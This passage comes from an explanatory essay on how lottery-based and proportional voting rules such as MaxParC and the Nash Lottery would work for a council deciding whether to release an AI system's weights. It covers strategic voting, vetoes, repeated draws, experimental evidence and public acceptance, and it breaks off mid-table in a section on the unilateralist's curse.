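No faction can improve its position in any of these cases by changing only its own ballots. Each would like the others to believe that it will never compromise. If F1 convinces the minorities of this before the vote, they do best by rating Z at 56, and F1 then does best by refusing to compromise. If the minorities instead insist on ratings of 1, F1 does best by approving Z, but the minorities risk ending up with 0.25 and 0.20. Conditional approvals let a council enforce a fair compromise, but the factions still have to agree on the conditions.

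### Changing the menu or the electorate

A faction can also try to influence the result before voting starts, for instance by adding near-copies of an option. Heitzig and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' chances under the Nash Lottery or MaxParC, unless there are ties.

The proportional veto is much easier to influence in this way, because the number of options a group can veto depends on how many are on the menu. With the council's five options, the proportional veto core consists of Y and Z. Suppose F1 proposes a second, slightly different general release, which everyone ranks just below R. With six options, F1 can strike off three instead of two. It prefers R, the near-copy and Y to Z, so it can now block Z by striking off the other three. F2 and F3 together still block both general releases, which leaves only Y. By adding an option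 that can't win, F1 has removed the only compromise that F3 values. Under the Nash Lottery and MaxParC, Z would still win.

Near-copies of a compromise are riskier under MaxParC, because F1's ratings can decide between two versions of Z that everyone approves. F1 could propose a version with a weaker audit that is worth more to its own members but only 0.3 to everyone else. F2 and F3 can protect themselves by rating the new version at 0 if they notice the difference in time.

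A second target is the list of voters. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* summarises a paper by the institute's Seth Baum on AI systems that would base their decisions on society's combined values. Baum argues that designers could rig the result by choosing whom to include, how to measure their values and how to combine them. Not every such change is an abuse, and one of his examples is the women's suffrage movement, which changed who could vote.

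In a council of organisations, a member could split into several bodies and claim a seat for each. Lottery-based rules make this more attractive than majority rule does. Under majority rule, if F1 has 55 of 100 seats, its opponents gain nothing unless they add at least ten. Under a rule with proportional power, every extra seat helps. If each of F2's 25 members split in two and the council accepted them all, F2 would have 50 of 125 seats, and its guaranteed chance would rise from 25% to 40%. F1's would fall to 44% and F3's to 16%.

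A council could avoid this by giving each organisation a fixed weight, which its branches would have to share. The model used by Brandt and colleagues already allows participants to bring different amounts to a common pool, and splitting an amount in two doesn't increase it. The council would still have to decide how much weight each organisation deserves, which no voting rule can settle.

### Spare vetoes

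Voters can also manipulate the proportional veto core by lying about their rankings. They can gain by not wasting a veto on an option that others will remove anyway. Suppose four voters rank three options as follows, so that any two of them can strike off an option they both rank last:

| Voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a*, *c*, *b* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* |

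Voters 3 and 4 can strike off *c* without help, and the core is *a* and *b*. If voter 1 falsely ranks *b* last, voters 1 and 2 can strike off *b* as well. That leaves only *a*, voter 1's favourite.

Ianovski and Kondratev show that a computer can find such lies quickly, in time polynomial in the numbers of voters and options. Their method is for a pessimist, who judges the core by its worst option. It puts every option the voter prefers to that one at the top of the false ballot. It then looks for a remaining option that some group would block if the voter ranked it next, adds it, and repeats. The lie works if the method fills the ballot, and no successful lie exists if it runs out of options it can add before then. They left open whether an optimist, who judges the core by its best option, can manipulate it. A pessimist still needs to know how everyone else will vote, which is easier to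 find out in a small council with well-known factions than in a large electorate.

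## Can defenders of the status quo still block a decision?

Voting strategically takes some skill, but a faction that prefers the status quo may not need any. If a council can act only by agreement, the faction can refuse to agree. Whether this works depends on the **fallback**, which is what happens if the council doesn't agree.

Suppose the council is negotiating over Z, the audited release that is worth 0.8 to everyone. The table shows what each faction gets if the talks fail.

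| Fallback | F1 | F2 | F3 | Who gains by refusing Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo stays | 0 | 0 | 1 | F3 |
| The majority decides | 1 | 0 | 0 | F1 |
| Benchmark lottery | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | nobody |

Under unanimity, F3 can secure N by refusing to agree, and with a majority fallback, F1 can get its way by waiting for negotiations to fail. If the fallback is the benchmark lottery, F3's refusal gives N only a 20% chance, so F3 does better with any compromise worth more than 0.20 to its members. The thresholds for F1 and F2 are 0.55 and 0.25. Larger factions can still hold out for better terms than smaller ones, but none can guarantee its first choice by refusing to compromise.

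### Dissent without a veto

Unanimity has another drawback, which affects even groups whose members all want the same thing. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) compares the commonly used unanimous rules, under which members can only consent or block, to majority rule with veto power. The second rule also lets members vote against a proposal without vetoing it, and the proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. When members have incomplete information about a proposal, majority rule with veto power is Pareto superior, meaning that it makes some members better off and none worse off.

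*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) tested this with groups of nine. In each round, a computer secretly chose a blue jar or a red jar with equal probability and showed each participant one ball from it. Seven out of ten balls in each jar matched the jar's colour. The group then voted, without talking, on which jar it was. Red was the status quo, so under unanimity a single vote for Red made Red the group's decision. Every member earned 100 points for a correct decision and 10 for a wrong one. The next table gives the share of wrong decisions in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

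| Rule | Predicted mistakes | Observed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 34.0% | 38.3% |
| Majority with veto power | 9.9% | 12.7% |
| Simple majority | 9.9% | 12.3% |

Almost all the extra mistakes under unanimity were cases where a group kept the status quo when it should have changed it. For example, when five of the nine balls were blue, Blue was the right choice, but groups behaving as the participants did would have chosen it only 4% of the time.

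In theory, participants with a red ball should often have ignored it. Under unanimity, one person's vote matters only if the other eight all vote for Blue. If those eight were voting by the colour of their own ball, there would be eight blue balls against one red, and Blue would be the better bet. The model predicts that participants with a red ball would block Blue 23% of the time, but they did so 47% of the time. When they could vote against Blue without vetoing it, they did that about 95% of the time and used the veto about 2% of the time.

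The advantage disappears if one warning is enough to settle the question. In a second version of the experiment, 99% of the balls in the blue jar were blue and 30% of those in the red jar were red, so a red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one. Eight blue balls favoured the blue jar by only 16 to 1, so a single red ball outweighed them. Unanimity and majority rule with veto power did about equally well in this version.

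The experiment did not involve AI, but a council on AI could receive both kinds of warning. A member who knows of an ambiguous test result should be able to vote against a release but not block it. The case for a veto is much stronger when a member knows of a failure that a safe system would almost never produce.

This reform wouldn't help against F3, however, because F3 wants a different outcome from everyone else, while the participants shared a goal and differed only in what they had seen. Bouton and colleagues point out that all unanimous rules are equivalent when members already know what they want, because a proposal then passes only if it leaves nobody worse off. F3 would veto Z under either rule. The ban on talking also matters, because members with the same goal could otherwise have pooled their information before voting.

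### Vetoes at the United Nations

The UN Security Council shows what happens when veto holders do want different things. In its predecessor, the Council of the League of Nations, any member could block action, which led to gridlock. The UN's founders therefore gave the veto to only five permanent members, as Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts. By 7 April 2026, those five had cast 320 vetoes against 265 proposals, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18.

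Vetoes have become more frequent. Permanent members of the Security Council cast 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years, more than three times the yearly rate. Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since 2011. In June and September 2025, the United States vetoed two drafts on the Middle East that all 14 other members supported, according to SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025). If the 15 members had used Random Ballot and voted the same way, the United States would have had about a 7% chance of stopping each draft.

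The Security Council veto had a serious argument behind it, though. The League of Nations had faltered without the United States, and the major powers would not join a new organisation that could overrule them on war and peace. States also accepted that a major power should be able to block enforcement that might involve its forces. A council on AI could face the same demand from any developer or government whose cooperation it needed.

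A veto is hard to take back once granted. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block the abolition of its own veto. Milder limits on the veto have not worked much better. The Charter requires Security Council members to abstain from some votes on disputes to which they are a party. Security Council Report cites research that found that members complied in eight cases between 1946 and 1951 and failed to comply in 16 between 1952 and 1990. A council on AI that began by requiring unanimity might find it very difficult to switch to a lottery later, because the factions that benefited from unanimity would have to agree.

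The European Union is having a similar argument. In a September 2026 letter, eleven member states called for limits on national vetoes in foreign policy, warning that "otherwise we will have legitimacy but no strength", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. They proposed more use of "constructive abstention", which lets a member withhold support without blocking the others. Bouton and colleagues model constructive abstention as strategically equivalent to majority rule with veto power, so it would help members with doubts but wouldn't stop a determined opponent from blocking a decision. A week after the letter, Euronews reported a new case in *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026).

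### One hold-out in a hundred

Heitzig and colleagues claim that the Nash Lottery and MaxParC keep supporters of the status quo from blocking decisions. F3 can't impose N with 20 votes out of 100, but a much smaller group can prevent a compromise.

Suppose all 100 members rate Z at 1 under MaxParC, and then one member of F3 changes that rating to 0. At most 99 members can now approve Z. Their share (0.99) plus their rating (0.01) equals exactly 1, but MaxParC requires a sum greater than 1, so Z gets no approvals. If F1 and F2 have also rated Y at 21, as in the council's ballots, Y gets an 80% chance and N gets 20%. One voter has raised the chance of no release from zero to 20%, although a single voter's proportional share is only 1%.

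Most members of F3 would lose by this, because they would get 0.20 instead of 0.80. But a member who thought Z was almost as bad as a general release would gain, and a single member can do it. Rating Z at 0 by mistake would have the same effect. If each of the 100 members independently had a 1% chance of rating Z at 0, for whatever reason, the chance that nobody did would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

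A higher rating largely solves this problem. If everyone else rates Z at 6, Z survives up to five hold-outs, since 0.95 + 0.06 is greater than 1. If each member still has a 1% chance of refusing, Z would survive more than 99.9% of the time.

The drawback is that five voters can free-ride. If all five belong to F2, its expected value rises from 0.80 to 0.81, while F1's and F3's fall to 0.76. That loss may be acceptable as protection against a collapse, but the factions could easily compete to free-ride. If five members of F1 and five of F2 backed only their favourite, ten approvals of Z would be missing instead of five. Z would fail, Y would fail with it, and the council would return to the benchmark lottery.

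The strictest faction also determines how many hold-outs the compromise can survive, unless the others are prepared to go ahead without that faction. Suppose F1 and F3 rate Z at 6 but F2 insists on 1. A single hold-out in F3 makes F2's condition fail, so 26 members no longer approve Z. The others tolerate only five hold-outs, so they stop approving it too.

An opinion poll before the main vote could help. In their computer simulations, Heitzig and colleagues gave voters several such polls and a phase in which they could keep revising their ballots. If a poll in the council revealed one immovable opponent of Z, the other 99 members could raise their ratings to 2. Z would then have a 99% chance of winning, and the opponent's favourite would have a 1% chance. Heitzig and colleagues accept this kind of result as a consequence of proportional power. But a poll also gives voters a reason to pretend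 to be immovable.

The Nash Lottery is less vulnerable to a hold-out if the other voters are honest. Suppose one member of F3 rates N at 100 and everything else at 0, while the other 99 voters rate every option at its true worth. The best lottery then gives N a chance of about 1.3% and Z the remaining 98.7%. But if the factions lower their ratings of Z to stop F1 from exploiting it, Z only ties with the benchmark lottery, and a single hold-out can change the result. Under both rules, then, the ballots that best deter free-riders also make it easiest for a single opponent to change the result.

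### Stalling before the vote

A faction can also preserve the status quo by preventing the vote. Heitzig and Simmons assume that the list of options is already settled, but members of a real council could argue for months about which options to include, who deserves a seat and whether the test results are complete. The AI system would remain unreleased in the meantime.

F3 benefits from delaying the vote. Suppose the decision matters for the next 24 months, its value builds up evenly over time, and F3 can delay the vote by six months. If the council then elects Z, F3 gets the full value of N for six months and 0.8 for the other 18, so its average rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The averages for F1 and F2 fall to 0.60. F3 gains more from delay when it expects less from the vote. If Z isn't on the menu and the council would choose Y with probability 80% and N with 20%, the same delay doubles F3's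 average from 0.20 to 0.40.

Some proposals in the Security Council also never reach a vote. Security Council Report points out that the threat of a veto can prevent a decision, so counting only the vetoes cast understates the veto's effect.

A council could write the date of the vote into its founding rules and hold the draw on that day with whatever menu it has. A boycott would then be a poor tactic under MaxParC if there is no minimum attendance. If F3's members stayed away, the official would draw only from the other ballots. In the case without Z, Y would certainly win, because the 80 members of F1 and F2 would still meet their own condition. F3 would therefore lose its 20% chance of N.

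A fixed date can also cause problems, since safety tests may take longer than expected. The council could allow for this by including a postponement among the options, such as "no release for six months". Members who wanted more evidence could then vote for that option instead of having to obstruct the vote, and its chance of winning would be proportional to its share of the votes.

Disputes over the menu of options are harder to avoid. The UN Charter exempts procedural questions from the veto, but if the council settled such questions by simple majority, F1 could leave N off the menu and F3 would have nothing to vote for. A more permissive rule would be safer, such as admitting any option that five members propose. MaxParC suits such a rule because adding decoys doesn't help anyone's favourite.

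Someone would still have to decide whether each option was lawful and respected basic rights. F3 could argue that a general release fails this test, and F1 could argue that a ban on release violates the developer's rights. Whoever rules on these objections can veto options before the council votes, whatever voting rule it uses.

### Voting until the release wins

So far, the status quo has had the advantage, but it can also be at a disadvantage. Opponents of releasing downloadable weights have to win every time, because the council can vote again next month if the draw selects N but can't bring the weights back once they are released.

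Heitzig and colleagues rely on repetition to make lotteries fair, because over many decisions each group wins about its share. That argument fails when the repeated votes concern the same irreversible step. If supporters of release have a share *s* of the votes and the draws are independent, the chance of a release within *k* draws is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The table applies this formula to a series of yes-or-no votes.

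| Share for release | After 1 draw | After 2 | After 3 | After 7 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 65.7% | 91.8% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 52.2% | 71.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6.8% | 11.4% |

With monthly votes, a group of 10% would be more likely than not to get the release it wants within seven months, even if the other 90% opposed it. Under majority rule, it would never succeed. Repeated draws therefore give a small minority far more than proportional power if the outcome it wants is permanent.

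Repeating the vote also weakens the reason to compromise. Suppose R means releasing the weights, and the council can vote again whenever the draw selects L or N. If every faction backs only its favourite, R's chance is 55% after one draw, 79.75% after two and 90.9% after three. Z is worth 0.8 to F1, so two draws are almost as good for F1 and three are better, if it doesn't mind the wait. F1 would therefore do best to refuse Z and keep asking for another vote. A majority fallback creates the same problem. The benchmark lottery discourages F1 from refusing only if the council treats the result as final.

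The obvious remedy is a minimum interval between votes. If the council could vote only once a year, a group of 10% would need six years to get its seven draws. F3 would gain much less from the interval. With 80% in favour of release, the release would lose only a quarter of a draw on average before going ahead, so the average delay would be three months.

A better remedy might be to make the result binding for a fixed term that covers most of the period in which the decision matters. If the system would be obsolete in two years, a two-year term would make the first draw final in practice. The term would also have to apply to compromises, or F1 could accept Z today and call a vote on R next month.

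A binding result is a problem if important new evidence appears. The council could allow early reopening of the question, but it would have to decide how many votes that requires. If 80 votes were enough, F1 and F2 could reopen the question the day after a draw for N. If it took 81, F3 could veto any second vote, however good the new evidence was. An outside body could judge the evidence instead, but it would then control when the council votes again.

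The council could also plan for a limited number of votes and adjust the odds. For N to have a 20% chance of winning all three draws, it would need about a 58% chance in each. Supporters of release would probably find these odds hard to accept, especially if they expected to win the first vote with 80% support.

The council could also use the same random number for every vote on a system, an option Heitzig and colleagues do not discuss. For a yes-or-no vote, an official would draw a number between 0 and 100 once for each system and keep it sealed. No release would win whenever its percentage of the votes was higher than that number. If 20% of the council opposed release at every vote, the chance of no release would stay at 20% however often the council voted, because the number would not change. If better test results reduced the opposition to 10%, a system that had lost the first vote would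 have a 50% chance of winning the second. The members would have to trust that nobody had looked at the number or replaced it between votes.

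## How well do these rules perform, and do people accept them?

The council in the running example has a compromise that everyone likes, which many real groups lack. Heitzig and colleagues therefore tested ten voting rules on almost 3 million decision problems, randomly generated by computer, to see how good the results are likely to be.

Five of the rules were majoritarian: plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting, and the Simpson–Kramer method, which elects any option that beats every rival head to head. The other five were proportional: Random Ballot, the Nash Lottery, MaxParC and two older rules that adopt a compromise if it is unanimous and otherwise hold a benchmark lottery. The problems differed in the number of options, the size of the group, the scope for compromise and the voters' attitudes to risk. The simulated voters were lazy, honest or strategic, and the strategic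 ones gained no clear advantage over the lazy ones.

The table shows how satisfied the average voter was, on a scale where a voter's least-preferred option counts as 0% and the favourite as 100%.

| Rules | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | 67% |
| Simpson–Kramer, Nash Lottery, MaxParC | 61% |
| Random Ballot and the two unanimity rules | 57% |

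MaxParC reached 91% of the satisfaction of the best majoritarian rules, which Heitzig and colleagues take as a sign that it led voters to support good compromises. But its gain over Random Ballot, which gives voters no reason to compromise, was modest. Satisfaction was 57% under Random Ballot, 61% under MaxParC and 67% under the best rules. The two unanimity rules did no better than Random Ballot, which suggests that most of MaxParC's gain came from partial compromises.

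### How much is left to chance?

Heitzig and colleagues measure the randomness of a lottery by its **Shannon entropy**, which is

−Σ *p*(*x*) · log₂ *p*(*x*), summed over all options *x* that have a chance of winning.

The entropy is 0 if one option is certain to win and 1 for a fair coin toss, and it grows as the probability spreads over more options. The council's benchmark lottery (55%, 25% and 20%) has an entropy of 1.44. If F1 and F2 agree on Y, the draw is between Y at 80% and N at 20%, and the entropy falls by half to 0.72. If everyone agrees on Z, the entropy is 0.

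| Result in the simulations | MaxParC | Nash Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, compared with Random Ballot | 56% | 77% |
| Average chance of the likeliest option | 69% | 56% |
| Share of decisions with a certain winner | 19% | 11% |

MaxParC was less random because it gives the most widely approved option a winning probability equal to its full share of approvals. Even so, a random draw settled about four in five decisions, so the simulated voters evidently rated many options at exactly 0.

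Other lottery rules rely much less on chance. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, study one that holds a draw only if no option beats all its rivals head to head. They cite simulations with 15 voters in which one option beat all the others 98% of the time when there were three options, and 59% of the time when there were 50. They expect people to accept a lottery more easily if it is less random. But in the council, R beats all its rivals, so a council can't reduce chance this way without also giving up proportional power.

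### Average welfare and the worst-off voter

Whether the lottery-based rules did better or worse than majority rule depended mostly on how the simulation generated the voters' preferences, but also on the measure of welfare. Heitzig and colleagues used the voters' average utility, an egalitarian measure, and Gini–Sen welfare, which falls between the two and is the average reduced in proportion to inequality.

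In the simplest model, each voter's utility for each option is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A draw among many options is then worth about 0.5 to everybody. A single option is also worth about 0.5 on average, but some voters love it and others hate it, and this inequality cuts its Gini–Sen welfare to about one third. The proportional rules therefore scored higher on this measure, although the majoritarian rules had slightly higher average utility.

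In the spatial models, voters and options are points in a space of political positions, and voters prefer options close to them. Suppose three voters stand at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, with an option at each point, and a voter's loss is the square of the distance to the winner. If the middle option wins, the outer voters lose 1 each and the middle voter loses nothing. If a coin toss decides between the two ends, each outer voter loses either 0 or 4, which averages 2, and the middle voter loses 1. Everybody is therefore better off with the middle option. Majoritarian rules tend to choose such an option because it usually beats its rivals head to head. In two of the spatial models, these rules had higher Gini–Sen welfare than the proportional rules.

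None of these models represents a vote on an AI release. If stakeholders disagreed only about how cautious to be, their positions might lie along a line, and a majority vote would probably select the middle one. In the council of 100, however, the factions want different things, and the majority's favourite is worth nothing to the rest.

Heitzig and colleagues also compare what MaxParC costs with how unequal majority rule is. In more than 75% of the problems, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times as large as the average voter's loss from switching to MaxParC. The council without Z comes very close to that ratio:

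- **Range voting** with honest ballots elects Y. The average value is 0.72 and F3 gets 0, so the gap is 0.72.
- **MaxParC** gives Y 80% and N 20%. F1 and F2 get 0.72 and F3 gets 0.20, which makes an average of 0.616.

The average voter loses 0.104 from the switch, and 0.72 is 6.9 times as much. Heitzig and colleagues conclude that the loss from fairness and consensus is small compared with the inequality of majority rule.

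The comparison overstates MaxParC's advantage, because it counts all the inequality under range voting, not just the part that MaxParC would remove. In this example, MaxParC narrows the gap from 0.72 to about 0.42, and only before the draw. Afterwards, either Y has won and F3 has nothing, or N has won and the other 80 voters have nothing. Having had more equal prospects before the draw may not console the losers.

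### Would people choose MaxParC?

In most of the simulated problems, a majority preferred the results of the majoritarian rules, as expected of rules that give majorities what they want. Heitzig and colleagues ran an online experiment in March and April 2021 to test whether real people have the same preference. Of the 1,096 people who started, 420 failed an attention check and 60 dropped out, leaving 616.

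The participants played in groups of five, with new partners in every round. Each group chose one of five ways to divide points, worth one US cent each, among its members. The options resembled the council's menu. One favoured a majority of three members, two favoured members of the minority, and the other two were a partial and a full compromise. Everyone played eight rounds with plurality voting and eight with MaxParC, then chose which rule to use for two more rounds.

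At the start, each participant received a random "advantage value", which determined how often they would belong to the majority. If everyone had cared only about their own earnings and understood the game perfectly, 44.8% would have chosen MaxParC. The actual share, as published, was 32%, although a timeline on the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's page about *vodle*, an app based on MaxParC, gives it as "almost half".

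Several things influenced the choice:

- **Position:** participants with a higher advantage value were more likely to choose plurality voting.
- **Earnings:** those who had earned more under one rule tended to choose that rule, even after allowing for their advantage value.
- **Difficulty:** those who found MaxParC hard to understand were more likely to choose plurality voting.
- **Risk:** risk-averse participants were less likely to choose plurality voting, although Heitzig and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

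The last result makes sense if risk-averse people saw that they could avoid the draw by supporting a compromise. The more risk-averse participants did rate the full compromise higher. Neither dislike of inequality nor playing a version of the game with more unequal payoffs predicted participants' choices.

Participants earned almost the same on average under both rules, with 36.3 points per round under plurality voting and 35.5 under MaxParC, so MaxParC's appeal had to come from how it shared out the money. More than 68% of participants agreed that MaxParC was fair. But 68% chose plurality voting, so at least 36% must have called MaxParC fair and still decided against it.

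The experiment may have made MaxParC look more reliable than it would be among people. Simulated players filled empty places in about 46% of the plurality rounds and 53% of the MaxParC rounds, and they always played the equilibrium strategy, so they supported compromises as the theory predicts. A typical round was worth about 36 cents, and the participants had 45 seconds to decide and couldn't talk to each other. A council on AI would have far more at stake, but it would also have months to learn the rule and discuss the options.

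### Fair, but not acceptable

Psychologists have found the same split between calling chance fair and wanting to use it. In *Decisions by coin toss*, Keren and Teigen (2010) told students about a hospital with only one free intensive-care unit and two people injured in a car crash, an old woman and the young man who had caused it. Of the students who compared the arguments for saving each person, 59% found the arguments equally strong. Only 17% of those who had to choose what to do would toss a coin, but 36% of other students chose the coin when they had to name the fairest solution. In a story about two patients who needed the same kidney, 53% found the arguments equally strong and 26% would toss a coin.

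Keren and Teigen suggest that people expect decisions to rest on reasons and want someone to be responsible for them. In one of their examples, Michigan's supreme court publicly reprimanded a judge who had flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. They also cite a large Swiss survey from the 1990s, in which only 26% of respondents found a lottery acceptable for deciding where to store nuclear waste. Negotiation and a decision by foreign experts were more popular.

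People seem to feel the same about chance in decisions made by AI. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked crowdworkers what should happen when two equally good models disagree about a person, for instance about whether to interview a job applicant. Of six solutions, the most popular was to let a human expert decide, and the least popular was to choose at random, which some philosophers recommend.

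These results don't apply directly to lottery-based voting. In all these cases, somebody would toss a coin instead of weighing the arguments, and the people affected couldn't change the odds. Under MaxParC, the voters' ballots determine the odds, and the voters can avoid the draw by agreeing. A council might therefore find the rule easier to defend if it presented the draw as what happens when negotiations fail.

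*Procedural Preferences, Self-Interest, and Communication* (Harms, Landwehr and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that comes closer to a vote. In groups of three, 162 students decided whether to keep their unequal starting sums or share the money equally. First they chose between a majority vote and a "random decider", a member drawn by lot who would decide for everyone. With two options, the random decider is the same as Random Ballot. A student whose interests differed from the other two's was sure to lose a majority vote but had a one-in-three chance of winning with the random decider.

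When these students knew everyone's starting sum, an estimated 20% still chose the majority vote. The share rose to 62% when they could also chat beforehand. Harms and colleagues had expected conversation to remind people of democratic norms, but they point out that it can also help selfish players to persuade or trick others. In either case, minorities that stood to gain from a lottery often persuaded themselves, or were persuaded by others, to reject it. Members of a real council would certainly talk before choosing a rule, so support for MaxParC might be lower among them than among the online participants, who could not talk. However, the random decider offered no compromise, and a group that could talk might see more use in a rule that does.

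### Accepting a defeat

The losing side also needs to accept the decision as legitimate, which political scientists call **losers' consent**. The evidence on this comes from decisions made without a lottery, but it shows what might help people accept losing one.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which each of 181 people faced decisions they opposed, on questions such as a higher minimum wage. Some of them first explored a chart of other participants' views, where they could hear people describe the experiences behind their opinions. This group found the decisions more legitimate and trusted them more. But they weren't consistently more willing to engage with the other side, and seeing the range of views sometimes drew attention to divisions.

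The voting rule may also affect whether people accept the result. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let 1,703 residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs on 33 proposed projects. Each voter divided ten points among at least three projects, and the counting method gave every voter control of an equal share of the budget. Pournaras (2025) reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* that even voters who didn't win preferred such proportional methods and found them fairer than majority rule.

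That is encouraging for proportional power but provides little evidence about lotteries. Aarau could fund several projects at once, whereas F3 would get nothing if it lost a draw. F3 would also have to accept that the other side had won through luck as well as greater numbers.

### MaxParC as an app

Anyone can try MaxParC in vodle, a free web app that Heitzig and volunteers developed. Participants can watch the odds change as others vote, and can revise their own ratings until a deadline. *Announcing vodle, a web app for consensus-aiming collective decisions* explains that participants can also add options at any time, so anyone who sees the group splitting into camps has a reason to propose a compromise. A poll can either draw a single winner or divide a budget in proportion to the shares.

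Letting people revise their ratings helps a group find a compromise, but with a known deadline, one person could wait until the last second to break a full consensus, when nobody has time to respond. A council could prevent this by closing the vote at a random, unannounced moment.

The vodle app has not got far beyond testing. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research finished a minimal version in June 2022 and is still working towards a first stable release. On its project page, the institute asks for groups willing to try the app with the developers' support. On the app's landing page, it says the team cannot afford much server time, and it names no organisation that uses the app for its decisions. There is thus no public record of how MaxParC performs when a group with real conflicts uses it repeatedly, let alone for a decision as important as an AI release.

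### Why would a majority give up its power?

The people who would have to adopt a proportional rule are often the ones who would lose power under it. If the council currently decides by majority, F1's 55 members can vote down any change to the rule, and they have a reason to, because they value even Z less than R. In the online experiment, participants who were usually in the majority had the same reason to prefer plurality voting, and most of them chose it.

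One way around this is to choose the rule before anyone knows which faction they will belong to. The next table shows what a person could expect if they were equally likely to become any of the 100 members. It assumes that F1 would use its majority to impose R, and that voters under MaxParC would reach the best compromise available.

| Menu | Majority rule | MaxParC |
|---|---|---|
| All five options | 0.55 | 0.80 |
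| Without Z | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Without Y and Z | 0.55 | 0.41 |

MaxParC is the better choice when a compromise exists. If none exists, even people who don't know their own faction do better with majority rule, because they are more likely to end up in the largest faction than to win the draw. A founder of the council who cared only about expected value would therefore choose MaxParC only if they believed that compromises like Y and Z usually exist.

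Experience with a rule can also mislead people about its value. *Flip a coin or vote?* (Hoffmann and Renes, 2021) compared several decision rules in the laboratory, including majority voting and a coin flip. Participants seemed to prefer the rules under which they had earned more, rather than those that should earn them more in theory. Earnings had the same effect in the experiment with MaxParC. A trial period could therefore backfire. If the council held five draws and F3 had a 20% chance of winning each, F3 would have a 33% chance of winning none, and it might then reject the rule that protects it.

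Majority rule also benefits from habit. Pournaras describes a vicious circle in which officials avoid unfamiliar voting methods because they are untested in practice, so the methods stay untested. Aarau broke this circle for proportional budgeting, but no city has done the same for lotteries over a single decision. Heitzig and Simmons observe that even experts on election methods show little enthusiasm for rules that use chance, perhaps because they are mainly interested in large public elections.

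A majority may be more willing to share power if it can't rely on staying a majority. Hoffmann and Renes found that people's unwillingness to take part often stood in the way of more efficient rules, but less so when the less efficient alternative was risky. F1 would lose its majority if five of its members changed sides. Suppose the other factions would then choose something worthless to F1. If F1 thought it more than 20% likely that it would lose its majority, it would do better to accept MaxParC and a guaranteed 0.8 from Z. If Z were not an option, this threshold would rise to 28%.

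## Should chance decide a release that cannot be undone?

Heitzig and colleagues' working hypothesis is that groups should consider rules like the Nash Lottery and MaxParC when they decide often and the decisions are "not momentous". That covers the day-to-day running of an organisation and excludes large, infrequent elections. They write that few people would recommend choosing a government by flipping a coin. They did not design the two rules for decisions like an AI release.

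They give this limit because a lottery's fairness comes from averaging over many votes. If F3 has a 20% chance of winning each of 100 unrelated votes, it will win between 10 and 30 of them about 99% of the time, but in a single vote it wins everything or nothing.

Brandl and colleagues make much the same distinction. They write that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, and that many people would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy, but that a small group that keeps voting on where to hold its next meeting might welcome one. Their other examples are coworkers choosing a place for lunch and an internet radio station choosing the next song. They add that the law of large numbers does not help when a group draws only once, so a risk-averse voter may prefer a sure result to a lottery that is better on average.

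By these standards, a council that approves minor updates to a hosted system every fortnight, and can withdraw them, could reasonably use a lottery. Releasing a frontier system's weights meets neither condition. Heitzig and colleagues point out that people already live with unavoidable risk, and a release is a gamble under any voting rule. But a lottery adds an avoidable risk that the council will carry out an option most of its members consider a serious mistake.

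### A small group's share of a disaster

Proportional power protects reckless minorities as well as cautious ones. How much this matters depends on the stakes, which don't affect the odds under these rules. Suppose 99 council members agree on Z, which they value at 0.8, and one member insists on R, which the others value at −100 because they expect a disaster. R has a 1% chance, so the vote is worth 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 100 ≈ −0.21 to each of the 99, which is worse than an option worth nothing.

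A related problem arises when many people can each act alone. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia for hunting. Many others could have introduced rabbits and had not, but one optimist was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the **unilateralist's curse**, which is that a group will take a step too often if each member can take it alone, even if everyone wants only the common good.

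In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an initiative whose true value is *V*. Each estimate equals *V* plus a random error, and each person acts if their own estimate is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

If an initiative's true value is one standard deviation below zero and people's errors in estimating it are normally distributed, each person has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it is beneficial. With four people judging independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50%. The problem is worse if nobody can reverse the step.

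Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides when anyone can veto. The next table applies their assumptions to a release on which five people each vote according to their own estimate of its value. The release's true value is one standard deviation below zero in the first column and one above zero in the second.

| Rule | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release fails |
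|---|---|---|
| Anyone can release | 58% | 0.01% |
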